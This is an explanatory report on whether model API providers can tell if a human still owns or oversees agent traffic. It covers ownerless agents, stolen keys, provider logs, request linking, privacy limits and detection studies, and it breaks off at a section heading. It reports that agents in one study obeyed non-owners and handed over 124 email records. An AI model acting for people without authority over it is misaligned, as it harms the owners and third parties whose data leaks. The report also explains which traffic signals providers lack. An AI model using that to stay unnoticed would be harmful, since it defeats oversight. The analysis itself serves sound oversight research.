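# Whether model API providers can tell if any human remains behind agent traffic

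## What it means for a human to remain behind an agent

A model API (application programming interface) is a paid service that lets a customer's software send text to an AI model and receive the model's output. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each sell access to their models this way. The customer's software may be a chat window that a person types into, or it may be an agent, which is a program that uses the model to carry out a task in many steps, such as fixing a bug or answering an email. An agent may run for hours or on a schedule while nobody types anything.

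A model API provider receives requests but does not see the people or programs that send them. An agent can keep sending requests after the person who set it up has changed jobs, died or forgotten about it, and the provider may have no obvious way to notice. Whether it could notice depends partly on what it means for a human to be "behind" an agent. Someone may take part in the agent's work, or may only know that the agent is running and be able to stop it.

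### How an agent uses a model API

Suppose an analyst at a retail company wants a summary of each day's sales. She opens an account with a provider and creates an API key, a secret string that identifies the account. Then she writes a short program and puts it on a rented server. Engineers call such a program a harness: it sends requests to the model, runs the tools that the model calls for and returns the results. Each night goes like this:

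1. At 2 a.m. a scheduler on the server starts the harness. The harness sends the provider a request that contains the key, the analyst's instructions and a description of two tools, one for querying the sales database and one for sending email.
2. The model's reply is a tool call, a structured request that gives the name of the database tool and the query to run.
3. The harness runs the query on the company's own systems.
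4. The harness sends a new request containing the original instructions, the model's reply and the query result.
5. The model replies with a second tool call, this time for the email tool. The harness sends the email and reports back in a further request. The model answers with a short closing message, and the harness shuts down until the next night.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model gets a description of each tool and the result of each call, but never the tools' code. A turn covers everything between the analyst's instruction and the closing message. Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026), which describes OpenAI's coding agent, notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. Codex resends the whole conversation so far with every request, so each request is complete in itself.

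A message labeled "user" may also have been written by software, or by a person long before it was sent. Bolin explains that the Codex harness adds its own "user" message, giving the current folder and the type of command line, before it passes on anything the user has typed. In the analyst's case, the "user" message is a text she wrote months ago, which the harness has sent every night since.

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment in which they run. (It uses "harness" a little differently, for the instructions and guardrails around the model.) Ordinarily, an API provider runs only the model. But Anthropic also runs some tools, such as web search, and the service described in its *Claude Managed Agents overview* can run the whole loop on Anthropic's servers, including on a recurring schedule. When a schedule starts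 the agent, the provider knows that, but it still doesn't know whether anybody reads the results.

If the analyst leaves and nobody takes over her reports, the scheduler still starts the harness at 2 a.m. with the same key and instructions, and the email goes to a mailbox that no one opens. No step in the cycle depends on a person, though it does need a running server, a working key and somebody or something to pay the bill.

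Payments can also continue without a person. API customers commonly buy credit in advance and lose access when it runs out. But Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* describes an auto-reload setting that buys more credit whenever the balance falls below a chosen threshold, and according to OpenAI's *Setting up and managing prepaid API billing*, OpenAI turns its version on by default when a customer sets up billing. At both companies, purchased credit expires after a year. An abandoned agent on prepaid credit can therefore run for at most a year after the last purchase if auto-reload is off, but for as long as the card can be charged if it is on. OpenAI emails the customer when a reload fails, but this helps only if someone still reads those emails.

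### Four conditions and a stolen key

A human is most clearly behind an agent when they steer it turn by turn. A programmer asks for a change, the agent makes it and then waits for the next message, so the work stops if the programmer leaves.

Supervision is looser. A person watches, or half watches, while the agent works through a long task, and steps in when needed. In Anthropic's example, an agent is filing receipts from a business trip when a hotel charge fails because it exceeds a nightly cap. The agent pauses to ask whether it should look up the company's expense policy. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, a user can also approve a whole plan at the start and interrupt at any later point. The person may contribute one word in an hour, or none, but someone who steers or supervises still counts as a human in the loop, meaning a person who instructs, approves or corrects the agent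 while it works.

An unattended pipeline has no human in the loop, but it does have an owner, a person or organisation that knows the agent is running and could stop it. The sales report was an unattended pipeline for as long as the analyst had the job. *GenericAgent* (2026) describes an overnight session that began because the system detected that its user had been away for more than 30 minutes. The agent chose its own task under a preset policy that allowed inspection, reports, new tools and reversible maintenance but prohibited payments, publishing and destructive changes. It still had an owner, who had set those limits and would return.

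An ownerless agent is one that keeps running after it has lost its owner. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) lists the ways this can happen: the person dies, the person loses the keys needed to reach the agent, or the organisation falls apart. The paper is speculative design about agents that hold their own money on a blockchain and are built so that nobody can shut them down. By contrast, the provider of a commercial API can cancel a key in seconds. The paper also observes that nothing marks the moment an agent loses its owner ("the wallet still pays, the loop still runs"), and this applies to agents on commercial APIs too.

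An owner must know that the agent exists, because someone who doesn't is very unlikely to act if it goes wrong. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week study of agents in a live laboratory, defines the owner as the person who first configures the agent and keeps the authority to change or revoke its permissions. That definition suits a laboratory where everyone knows which agents are running. Under it, though, the forgotten report at the analyst's old employer still has an owner, because the company retains the right to switch it off. Nobody there will do so, because nobody knows the report exists, so it counts as ownerless until somebody finds it. The provider can also stop any agent that uses its models, but it doesn't count as an owner, because then every agent would have one.

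Anthropic's *Authentication* distinguishes personal keys, which stop working when their holder leaves the organisation, from an older type that belongs to a workspace and keeps working after its creator leaves. Anthropic now steers customers away from the older type so that keys do not outlive the people or workloads they belong to. But for shared or automated work it recommends a third type, tied to a "service account", because a personal key would break the production system when its holder left. The work most likely to run unattended therefore uses keys that keep working no matter who leaves.

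A stolen key also complicates the scheme. The thief copies the key and runs an agent on somebody else's account, perhaps steering every turn. The thief meets the definition of an owner, since the thief knows about the agent and can stop it. The account holder is real and reachable but doesn't know this agent exists. A provider that looked for signs of a person would find them and be wrongly reassured. If it wrote to the address on the account, it would reach the victim. In this one case that is the right result, because the victim can disable the key, as Anthropic tells customers to do with any key they suspect has leaked.

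### Even an observer can be an owner

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) grades agents by how much they involve their users. It defines autonomy as how far an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. This is separate from capability, so a very capable agent that must consult its user before each action has little autonomy. Each of the five levels corresponds to a different role for the user. The right-hand column below is an inference about API traffic and not part of the paper's framework.

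| Role of the user | What the user does | What reaches the provider from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans the work and makes the decisions; the agent helps on demand | Frequent requests |
| Collaborator | Edits the plan, does some of the tasks, can take over at any time | Frequent messages and edits |
| Consultant | Gives feedback and preferences, but cannot take direct control | Occasional messages, many of them answers to the agent's questions |
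| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential | Very little; the harness may handle an approval without passing on any text |
| Observer | Reads the activity logs and can use an emergency off-switch | Nothing after the first request |

The observer row matters most. At this level, the user cannot advise or correct the agent and can only switch it off. Someone who reads the logs and can switch the agent off is still its owner in the full sense. But if that person died one afternoon, the agent's requests that evening could be identical to those of the evening before.

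The levels also suggest which agents are likely to keep running without an owner. An agent built for an approver will eventually stop at a login page or a payment that needs a signature, while one built for an observer will try other approaches until something works. The agents that keep running without an owner should therefore tend to be those whose traffic never showed the provider much sign of a human.

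Feng, McDonald and Zhang use "user" to mean whatever issues the first request, whether a human or another AI. A research agent's user may be a second agent, whose own user may be a third. Identifying an agent's user therefore does not establish whether a person is at the top of the chain.

### Taking part and being able to stop it

The central difficulty is that a provider needs to know whether anyone is aware of the agent and could stop it, but can at best observe whether someone takes part in the work. Traffic can show participation because a new instruction or a correction has to reach the model. Anthropic has tried to measure the share of tool calls that involve a human, but even a perfect count would measure only participation.

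While the analyst still had her job, she read the sales report every morning and would have fixed the program before lunch if the figures had looked odd. The agent had an attentive owner by any ordinary standard, but its traffic contained no trace of her. It contained only the same instructions at 2 a.m., followed by database results.

A small furniture shop might put a support bot on its website, then fail and dissolve as a company. Nobody remembers the bot. The hosting is paid for another two years, and the API account charges a card belonging to a former director who doesn't check the statements. Customers keep writing to ask about their orders, and the bot quotes the returns policy and promises that a colleague will be in touch. The provider receives messages that people have just typed, with misspellings and growing irritation, so a test for human participation would rate this account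 among the most attended on the platform. Yet none of these customers can switch the bot off, and the former director, who could do so by cancelling the card, doesn't know it is still being charged.

The shop is invented, and so is the closest published parallel, an automated newsletter described in Fagan's *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026). The newsletter gathers articles, mails them to subscribers and handles its own payments. If the record of who owns it were lost, it would carry on exactly as before, but nobody would know whose it was. Fagan, a law professor, is concerned with how to tax such a thing. The difficulty for a provider is that the newsletter's behaviour would not reveal the loss.

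People who talk to an agent without owning it may not restrain it even mildly. Shapira and colleagues call them non-owners, and in their laboratory the agents carried out most non-owner requests that did not look harmful on their face. One agent gave a list of 124 email records to someone with no right to them. The study was designed to find weaknesses, not to estimate how common they are, but it does show that a human in the conversation can be the source of the trouble. In the laboratory an owner was around to repair the damage afterwards, but at the furniture shop nobody would be there to do so.

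### Why it matters whether anyone is left

An owner does several jobs that are easy to overlook while someone is doing them. According to Hu and Fangting, when the owner leaves, nobody monitors the agent to detect drift in its behaviour, and nobody corrects the drift, so it compounds. A support bot without an owner will quote outdated prices and laws indefinitely, and complaints about it will reach either nobody or the bot itself.

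The law also has trouble with agents that have no one behind them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that current doctrine traces harm to a principal, someone who bears obligations and whom an injured party can pursue. If an agent outlives its principal or becomes separated from it, no one fills that role. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets et al., 2025) considers an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and causes harm years after its owner's death. Under maritime law, a court can arrest a ship and sell it to satisfy a claim when the owner is out of reach, and the paper suggests that courts might seize an agent's operating funds in the same way.

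A court can only do that once somebody has noticed the agent. The hosting company and the bank that issued the card could also cut off the furniture shop's bot, but the hosting company may see little more than a running server, and the bank sees a small monthly charge. The model provider handles every message the bot receives and every reply it sends, and it can refuse the next request.

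## What a provider records and how requests can be linked

To find out whether an agent still has an owner, a provider would have to start with its own records. These consist of metadata about each request, the text of the messages, and the customer's account records. The metadata and text show what an agent does. The account records describe people more directly, but they rarely show which of the account's agents those people know about.

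### Three layers of records

Metadata is everything the provider can log about a request without reading the messages. When the analyst's harness starts at 2 a.m. and sends a request, the provider can log the time, network address, API key and model name. The request's headers, which are short labelled fields sent ahead of the messages, usually name the client software. The provider also counts input and output tokens (small chunks of text) because it charges by the token.

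Customers can see much of this themselves. Anthropic's *Usage and Cost API* gives an organisation's administrators token counts by the minute, hour or day, which they can break down by key, model or workspace (a subdivision of the account). For the sales report, a chart of these counts would show the same small bump at 2 a.m. every night, even after the analyst had left. Errors can be stronger evidence. For instance, when an organisation reaches its monthly spending cap, Anthropic returns an error for each request until access resumes. If an agent keeps sending failed requests for weeks, probably nobody is reading its logs.

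Anthropic gets finer detail from its own harness. Recent versions of Claude Code, when connected directly to Anthropic, send the name of each tool that has just run and how many milliseconds it took. These times exclude any wait at a permission prompt, so a long gap that they don't explain could be a person deciding whether to approve an action. It could also be one of the customer's own scripts running between steps.

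The text of the messages could reveal the most. A request may contain a correction that someone typed a minute ago, the name of the manager who is supposed to read a report, or only the same instructions as last night. The provider's privacy commitments limit how long it keeps this text and who may look at it. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API FAQ*, the company's auditing interface gives administrators no message content for API workloads. An administrator who finds an unfamiliar key can see how many tokens it uses, but has to find the harness to learn what the key is being used for.

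Account records show who signed in, who created a key, who changed the billing contact and when a card was last charged. OpenAI's *Audit Logs* lists 59 types of event, including successful and failed logins. An entry can identify either a signed-in user, with a network address, or an API key. According to OpenAI's *Admin and Audit Logs API for the API Platform*, these logs are separate from the content of requests, so they stay available for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and outputs the provider doesn't store.

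Anthropic keeps its equivalent, the Activity Feed, for six years, but recording starts only when a customer switches it on, and a small furniture shop is unlikely to have done so. The feed can also wrongly suggest that a person is active. According to Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed*, the company's own background processes can appear under a user's name, and a "viewed" event means only that an app loaded something. Support requests are harder to misread, because someone who writes in with the ID of a failed request almost certainly knows about the agent that sent it.

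Anthropic and OpenAI presumably hold more records than they show customers, such as sign-ins from before a customer turned on logging. But a recent sign-in shows only that somebody uses the account. If the account runs forty agents, that person may have forgotten one of them. To detect this, the provider would have to separate that agent's requests from the others'.

### Why requests are hard to group

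Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) says the company had "no reliable way" to group independent API requests into sessions of agent work. Each request is complete in itself, so the provider can answer it without knowing that there was an earlier one. One exception is an OpenAI interface whose uses, according to the company's *API Overview*, include "stateful interactions". A customer who chooses that option tells OpenAI which requests are linked.

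Anthropic avoided the problem by studying single tool calls. It examined a random sample of 998,481, each with the standing instructions and the conversation up to that point. A late request contains most of what came before it. The last request of the analyst's nightly run, for example, includes her instructions, the database query, the result and the email. But that request doesn't show what happened afterwards, what other agents were doing at the same time, or whether the same thing happened the night before. The method also over-represents long jobs, since an agent that makes 500 tool calls is about 500 times as likely to appear in the sample as one that makes a single call.

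Anthropic can follow a piece of work in Claude Code from start to finish because it builds both the harness and the model. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people. The company could not have counted sessions or people this way for its API customers' own agents.

Even perfect grouping of requests into sessions would not be enough to tell whether the analyst still works there, because one run of the sales report looks complete and healthy either way. To notice that she has left, the provider would have to connect that run with those of the past several months, and then with the account's sign-ins, key changes and payments.

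### Matching text, caches and identifiers

A provider can link requests most directly by comparing their text. Anthropic explains that on a normal turn in Claude Code, a request begins with the whole of the previous request and adds only the latest exchange. A provider could therefore chain requests by checking whether one begins with another. It could do this without storing the text by keeping a hash (a short code computed from the text) of each request's opening and comparing the hashes.

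This breaks down in several common situations:

- An agent may hand part of its task to a subagent, a helper with its own instructions and its own short history. The helper's requests needn't begin with anything from the main conversation.
- When a conversation grows too long, the harness may compact it, replacing the older messages with a summary. The next request then no longer begins with the previous one.
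- Thousands of customers may run the same open-source harness, with the same opening instructions. The key tells those customers apart, but one company running twenty copies of the harness under a single key will still look like one agent until the conversations diverge.

Templates can also help a provider link requests. The analyst's instructions are identical every night, so the provider could use the opening text to link a year of runs that share no conversation. But if her program writes the current date on the first line, an exact comparison fails. A looser comparison could ignore the date, but it would need access to the text itself and would wrongly merge more agents that are merely similar.

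Caching leaves evidence of the same match in the metadata. After processing a long opening, a provider can keep the intermediate results in memory for a while and reuse them for the next request that begins identically. It bills the reused tokens separately, so the usage record shows how much of each request came from the cache. A cache hit therefore suggests that the same customer sent the same opening recently, and the provider can tell this without anyone reading a message. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe the cache as isolated by workspace, which would rule out matches between different customers.

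Cache hits are still weak evidence that requests are linked. Arya, Bari and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads*, analysed metadata from more than 121 million model calls in four Microsoft 365 applications. In one application, a research agent, about 89 per cent of the text came from the cache when consecutive calls to the same model reached the same deployment (the same copy of the model on the same servers). When the next call went to another deployment in the same region, the share fell to 29 per cent. The average session used 4.5 deployments. A miss may therefore mean only that a request went to different machines, and a hit may come from an unrelated session that uses the same template. If an agent runs only once a night, the previous night's cache will probably be gone.

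Requests are much easier to link when customers send identifiers. Claude Code puts a session ID in a header, and Anthropic notes that this lets an intermediary group all of a session's requests without reading their contents. Identifiers can also link a subagent's requests to its parent's. NVIDIA's *Session IDs*, part of the documentation for its model-serving software, recommends one ID for each chain of reasoning and tool use. A subagent gets its own ID and can also send its parent's, so the operator can reconstruct the whole tree of agents.

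Microsoft's data show how much a provider could learn from a session ID and a counter of user turns. Arya and colleagues used these fields to separate calls that began with a user's request from calls that the application made on its own. The application's own calls made up 89 per cent of the total in the research agent and 60 per cent in an enterprise chat product. Although Microsoft runs these applications itself, only about 75 million of the 104 million chat calls had a valid session ID, and in another application the turn counter was empty. A provider of a public API would depend on thousands of outside customers to fill in such fields correctly.

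Many requests won't carry a useful identifier. At LLM Gateway, a service that passes requests to model providers, a request without an identifier has no session. A customer can also write one fixed ID into a program and forget about it, and the program will send that ID for as long as it runs. Anthropic warns operators that its agent IDs identify an agent, never a person or a device. Claude Code creates a new ID each time it starts a subagent, so these IDs don't help track a subagent from one night to the next.

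Anthropic's API also has a stricter check, though it was designed for another purpose. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the harness may send that reasoning back with later requests. The API can reject the reasoning if the earlier messages differ from those in the request that produced it. Anthropic can therefore test, at least for this traffic, whether a request continues an earlier conversation, and it may be able to link more requests now than in February. But the check can't connect tonight's sales report with last night's, because the two are separate conversations.

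### What intermediaries hide

Many requests reach the provider through another company's software, which can remove much of the evidence. Often this software is a gateway, a server that a company places between its developers and the model providers to control spending and choose models. When developers use Claude Code through a gateway, Anthropic receives the gateway's credential instead of each developer's login, and Claude Code by default stops sending its tool times. The gateway has to pass on a few technical headers, but it can drop the session and agent IDs. Three hundred developers may therefore look like one customer using one key from one network address.

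The gateway's operator can still tell which user sent each request. In the example in LiteLLM's *Claude Code*, a setup guide for one such gateway, a header labels each call with the customer organisation (Acme) and the member (acme-alice). If Alice leaves and forgets an agent that is still running, Acme could find it in the gateway's records, while the model provider might see no change at all. The provider can often still link requests from the same conversation, because Claude Code also writes a fingerprint into the request body, at the top of the standing instructions, that identifies the conversation but not Alice.

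Cloud companies also resell access to models, under different arrangements. AWS says that customers of Claude Platform on AWS can find their request volumes and token counts in Anthropic's console. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon runs the service and holds the customer's account, so Amazon would be best placed to notice an abandoned agent, and Anthropic might never see the traffic to its models.

Software companies hide the most people from providers. A tutoring company, for example, might send 10,000 pupils' questions to OpenAI with a single key. OpenAI recommends that such customers add a "safety identifier" to each request, such as a scrambled version of the pupil's username, but doesn't require one. Gateways can forward these identifiers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes passing them to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta without revealing who the user is.

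OpenAI's enforcement rules show how little it can distinguish between an organisation's users without identifiers. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, which covers its models with strong hacking abilities, an entire organisation can lose access over suspicious activity if it sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned. This is useful against a misbehaving pupil, but the identifiers refer to users, who, like the furniture shop's customers, may have no power to switch the agent off.

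A single key can therefore stand for thousands of people, one programmer, or nobody, as with the sales report after the analyst left. It can also stand for a mixture, which is worse because people's requests can hide an unattended job. If the tutoring company ran a nightly grading job on the same key and everyone who knew about the job left, the pupils' questions would make the key look attended while the grading job ran with no owner. A key can also look abandoned while its owner is still working, because the usage report doesn't assign activity in the Workbench, Anthropic's page for testing prompts, to any key.

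### What a website can see

Websites can tell much more easily than model API providers whether a person is at the other end, because they can run code in the visitor's browser and record how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested how well such signals separate people from AI browsing agents, which operate a real web browser on a user's behalf.

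Researchers built a website with three tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Each visitor got a private copy of the site, so the researchers knew who had made which clicks. Seven agents, including ChatGPT Agent, Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, made 1,000 runs each, and 56 undergraduates did the same tasks on their own computers. The site collected 418 features of the browser and device and 50 features of behaviour.

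The researchers then trained a classifier to decide whether each visit came from a human or one of the seven agents. They scored it with F1, which is 1 for a perfect result and falls when the classifier applies a label wrongly or misses a case. The classifier scored 0.82 on browser features alone, because several agents ran in ordinary browsers that looked alike. It scored above 0.999 on behaviour alone and made no errors when given both. Cloudflare's free bot management, a widely used defence, fully blocked only one of the seven agents.

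| Signal | What the website recorded | What a model API receives |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer | People moved it continuously; agents jumped straight to the spot they clicked | Nothing |
| Typing | People typed slowly and unevenly; agents pasted text, filled fields directly or left only milliseconds between keys | The finished text |
| Scrolling | People scrolled for longer than most agents and less regularly; agents moved the page in jumps | Nothing |
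| Browser and device | Fonts, screen size, time zone, processor and much else | Usually the client's name, and a network address |

Those scores depend partly on the classifier having seen the tasks in training. When Wang and colleagues trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the behaviour-only score fell as low as 0.63, although the combined score stayed above 0.93. Some of that drop may come from mistaking one agent for another, which lowers the score even if the classifier correctly rules out a human. The human sample was also narrow, and the researchers expect future agents to imitate people better. Still, websites can already measure the wide gap between a pointer that moves and one that jumps.

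An API provider lacks all of the behavioural features and nearly all of the browser ones. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) makes the same distinction in its survey of ways to reach a web service. A browser exposes its own characteristics and the visitor's actions as well as the request, while a command-line program or software development kit exposes only the request. In the paper's experiment, with 12 people and 720 visits to shopping pages, classifiers reached an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent, but they had 40 features from those visits.

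Even with all of FP-Agent's data, a provider would still have to work out whether a human remains behind an agent. The classifier decides whether a person or a program is using a web page, and a model API provider already knows that a program sent the request. Claude for Chrome would make the pointer jump to a button in the same way whether its owner was watching the screen or had died the week before. Pointer movements could help on the provider's own console, the one website that API customers visit in person. They might confirm that a human had signed in, but not that this human knew a particular agent was running.

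## What privacy commitments allow a provider to examine

Providers promise API customers that they will delete most message text within weeks and use it only for certain purposes until then. Both promises limit a provider's search for agents that no longer have a human behind them. If an analyst stopped correcting the sales report her agent writes six months ago, the messages that would show when she stopped are probably gone. And because the report breaks no rule, the provider may have no permitted reason to read the messages that remain.

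### How long the text lasts

Anthropic deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?* page. Its developer page, *API and data retention*, describes conversation content as "not retained by default". The two statements are hard to reconcile, so a customer can safely rely only on the 30-day limit. The developer page makes an exception for Covered Models, Anthropic's term for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for these models from June 9, 2026, on every platform that offers them.

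OpenAI writes prompts and responses to abuse monitoring logs, which it keeps for up to 30 days by default. It also stores the data that particular features need. Its Responses interface keeps each response for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off, and its Conversations and Agents interfaces keep data until the customer deletes it. Anthropic also keeps data until the customer deletes it in Claude Managed Agents, its service for running agents on its own servers. Nobody will delete the transcripts of an agent that has no owner, so these services may keep its records longer than those of supervised agents.

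Google sells its Gemini models through two services with different logging rules. On the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, context and output for 55 days, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*. On Google Cloud, Google logs prompts to most of its own models only if an automated classifier detects suspicious activity, and then keeps them for up to 90 days. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For one version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser cybersecurity restrictions, Google may log all prompts and responses for up to 30 days.

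With 30 or 55 nights of text, a provider could see that the instructions for the sales report didn't change during that time, but not that the analyst used to edit them every few weeks and stopped in March.

All three companies make exceptions to their privacy commitments where the law requires it. OpenAI removes API text from its logs after 30 days unless it is legally required to keep it. In 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve outputs it would otherwise have deleted. The order did not affect customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had not stored their data.

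### Zero data retention and its exceptions

Customers generally have to apply for zero data retention. Anthropic's customers ask the sales team, which enables it for one organisation at a time. OpenAI requires prior approval and lets approved customers choose the setting for the whole organisation or for a single project. It also offers a less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but leaves the storage features working. Under either arrangement, the customer becomes responsible for ensuring that its users follow OpenAI's policies, but if an agent has no owner, nobody is there to do this.

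Small customers may struggle to get zero data retention from Google. In *How to request Zero Data Retention (ZDR) for a Gemini Developer API*, a thread on the company's developer forum, T_tax asked how a small business that handles sensitive documents could apply. Other customers joined in, including a service that helps teachers assess schoolchildren's essays. A Google representative pointed them to the documentation, and one customer replied that it describes no application process.

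On Google Cloud, customers achieve zero data retention partly by avoiding features that store data. Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention* explains that Gemini models cache customer data for up to 24 hours by default, though customers can turn this off. Google also keeps queries for up to three days if an agent uses Google Search, and prompts and output for 30 days if it uses Google Maps. Customers can avoid this storage only by not using those two features.

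Providers can keep some content even under zero data retention. Anthropic may keep a session's inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated safety systems flag the session. OpenAI retains images that may show child sexual abuse so that staff can review them. It can also declare a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer if it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, but it must first notify that customer in writing.

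### What providers may use the text for

Limits on what logs may be used for restrict a provider more than limits on how long it may keep them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (effective March 23, 2026) permit logging on paid services "solely for detecting and preventing violations of the Prohibited Use Policy" and for legally required disclosures. OpenAI says it needs its logs to enforce its policies and agreements and to mitigate harmful uses of AI. Anthropic keeps text from Covered Models to look for patterns of misuse.

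An agent that keeps producing a sales report after the analyst has left isn't misusing the API, because its requests were acceptable while the analyst worked there and haven't changed. On a plain reading, Google's terms don't allow the company to search the text of requests for ownerless agents. OpenAI's phrase "harmful uses" is broader and might cover a support bot that gives customers dangerously outdated advice, but it would be hard to stretch to a harmless report that nobody reads.

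The companies also limit which employees can see the text. By default, no one at Anthropic can read conversations retained under the Covered Models policy. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag. Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot alter. Google lets authorised employees assess flagged text, but customers with a Master Agreement are exempt from human review by default. OpenAI staff cannot review the content of customers with zero data retention, apart from the exceptions above.

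If Google's employees find a problem, they may contact the customer, and Google may suspend the account if the customer doesn't address it. So if the furniture shop's bot set off a filter and nobody answered the email, Google could cut off the bot's access to the model without learning that the bot had no owner.

Google has much broader permission to use text from its unpaid services and from paying customers who choose to share data. Google's *Data logging and sharing* describes a discount of up to 50 per cent for customers who let Google use their data to improve its products. Human reviewers may read this text, but Google first disconnects it from the customer's account, API key and project, so a reviewer who came across an obviously abandoned agent could not tell whose it was.

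### When another company runs the model

A developer's retention terms may not apply when customers use its model through another company's cloud. The cloud company's terms apply instead on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic's usual retention policy still covers Claude Platform on AWS and a second Google Cloud service. Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee, wrote in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* that Microsoft keeps prompts sent to OpenAI's models on its cloud for up to 30 days and that OpenAI cannot access them.

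Anthropic and Google describe one of these arrangements differently. Anthropic says that text customers send to Covered Models through Google Cloud's Agent Platform stays in Google's cloud, but Google says that customers who want to use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5 there must agree to share their data with Anthropic for abuse monitoring. Both could be true if Anthropic's software analyses the data without moving it out of Google's cloud. Google mentions automated tools that "Model Providers" deploy, but neither company explains how this works.

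| Layer of records | Default retention | Zero data retention | Another company's cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata (times, token counts, keys, network addresses) | Kept under separate terms from the text | Mostly kept; on the Gemini API, Google clears identifying details before logging | The cloud company holds it if it runs the service |
| Message text | Up to 30 days at Anthropic and OpenAI and 55 days on the Gemini API, with longer periods for some features and flagged text | Nothing after the reply, apart from flagged text, legal duties and features that need storage | The cloud company holds any text; the developer gets little or none unless the customer shares it |
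| Account records (sign-ins, key changes, billing, support) | Kept | Kept | The cloud company holds most of them |

OpenAI's definitions show why metadata and account records last longer. Its zero data retention covers "customer content", meaning prompts and outputs. Account details, usage statistics, billing information and support requests are separate "system data", which OpenAI uses to manage and operate its services. Google likewise puts token counts, network addresses and authentication details under different terms from prompts. However, zero data retention on the Gemini API may remove more. A customer in the forum thread quoted documentation in which Google promises to clear identifiable metadata, such as network addresses and account IDs, before logging.

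A provider that honours zero data retention can usually still tell when an API key is used, how large the requests are and whether they fail. It can also tell when somebody last signed in, changed a key or updated a payment card.

### Why Clio would miss a single agent

Anthropic has a way to study message text without showing analysts individual conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described this system, called Clio, in a 2024 paper. It works roughly like this:

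1. A Claude model reads each conversation and writes a short description, such as "the user wants a daily summary of a shop's sales". Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, or clusters.
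3. Clio drops any cluster that contains too few conversations or comes from too few different accounts.
4. Claude writes a title and a summary for each remaining cluster, again without private details, and a further automated check looks for any that slipped through. Analysts can then browse the clusters from broad themes down to narrow ones.

The third step protects customers. If only one company were asking Claude about a certain unreleased drug, even a vague summary of that cluster could expose the company's plans.

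The same step hides the sales report. Suppose Clio keeps a cluster only if it includes at least 20 accounts. A report that ran every night for a year would produce 365 conversations, all from one account. If fewer than 19 other customers had similar reports, Clio would drop the cluster. If 19 or more did, the report would be grouped with theirs in a cluster called something like "producing daily sales summaries", and the cluster would not show which customer had lost its analyst. Lowering the minimum to one account would expose the report but also remove the privacy protection.

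Clio could still help a provider estimate how common abandoned agents are. Anthropic could have the model note whether each conversation contains an error about a mailbox that no longer exists. If hundreds of accounts showed such errors, the cluster would be large enough for Clio to keep, and Anthropic would learn that many agents are writing to nobody, but not which ones.

Anthropic has traced clusters back to accounts in safety investigations. Clio helped it find and remove a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, for example. But those accounts were breaking its rules, so Anthropic had a reason to identify them that it wouldn't have for the sales report.

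### Metadata can reveal a lot about people

A provider that can't examine most of the text might turn to metadata, but a study from October 2025 suggests that this can also harm privacy. In *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues tested what a network eavesdropper could learn from encrypted traffic between people and AI agents. The eavesdropper could see the size and timing of the data packets but couldn't read any messages.

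Agents can be identified from their traffic because they do different things in a characteristic order. One that draws diagrams sends a description, makes a single slow call to an outside service, then pauses. One that generates images ends with a large burst of data. The researchers prompted each agent to do the job it was built for and recorded the traffic. They split the recordings into short time slices, counted the packets and bytes in each, and trained a neural network on the counts.

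The network identified which of 50 agents was in use with an F1 score of 0.866, and distinguished five kinds of behaviour with a score of 0.924. When the traffic also included agents that the network had not seen in training, the median score for identifying an agent stayed above 0.80.

They then tried to infer people's occupations from the agents each person used. For 3,306 simulated users in occupations with high exposure to AI, the correct occupational category was among the top three guesses 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 25 per cent for three random guesses from the 12 categories. Accuracy fell to 58.9 per cent when the simulation covered all 923 occupations in a US database. For 49 real people, accuracy was 69.1 per cent, based on which agents they preferred to use.

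These results don't carry over directly to a model API. They come from people using finished agents, whose traffic includes images, files and web page activity that a model provider may never receive. The prompts were also chosen to bring out each agent's typical behaviour, which made the task easier. But a provider knows the exact token counts and which key sent each request, so it doesn't have to guess from packets, and it can follow an account for years.

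The study also identifies agents and occupations, not whether anyone is supervising the agent. But a provider that searched metadata for missing owners would learn sensitive things about people. If forty developers at one company stopped signing in on the same Friday, the provider might know about layoffs before the press reported them. A single key that went unused for three months might belong to someone who was ill.

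### What European law adds

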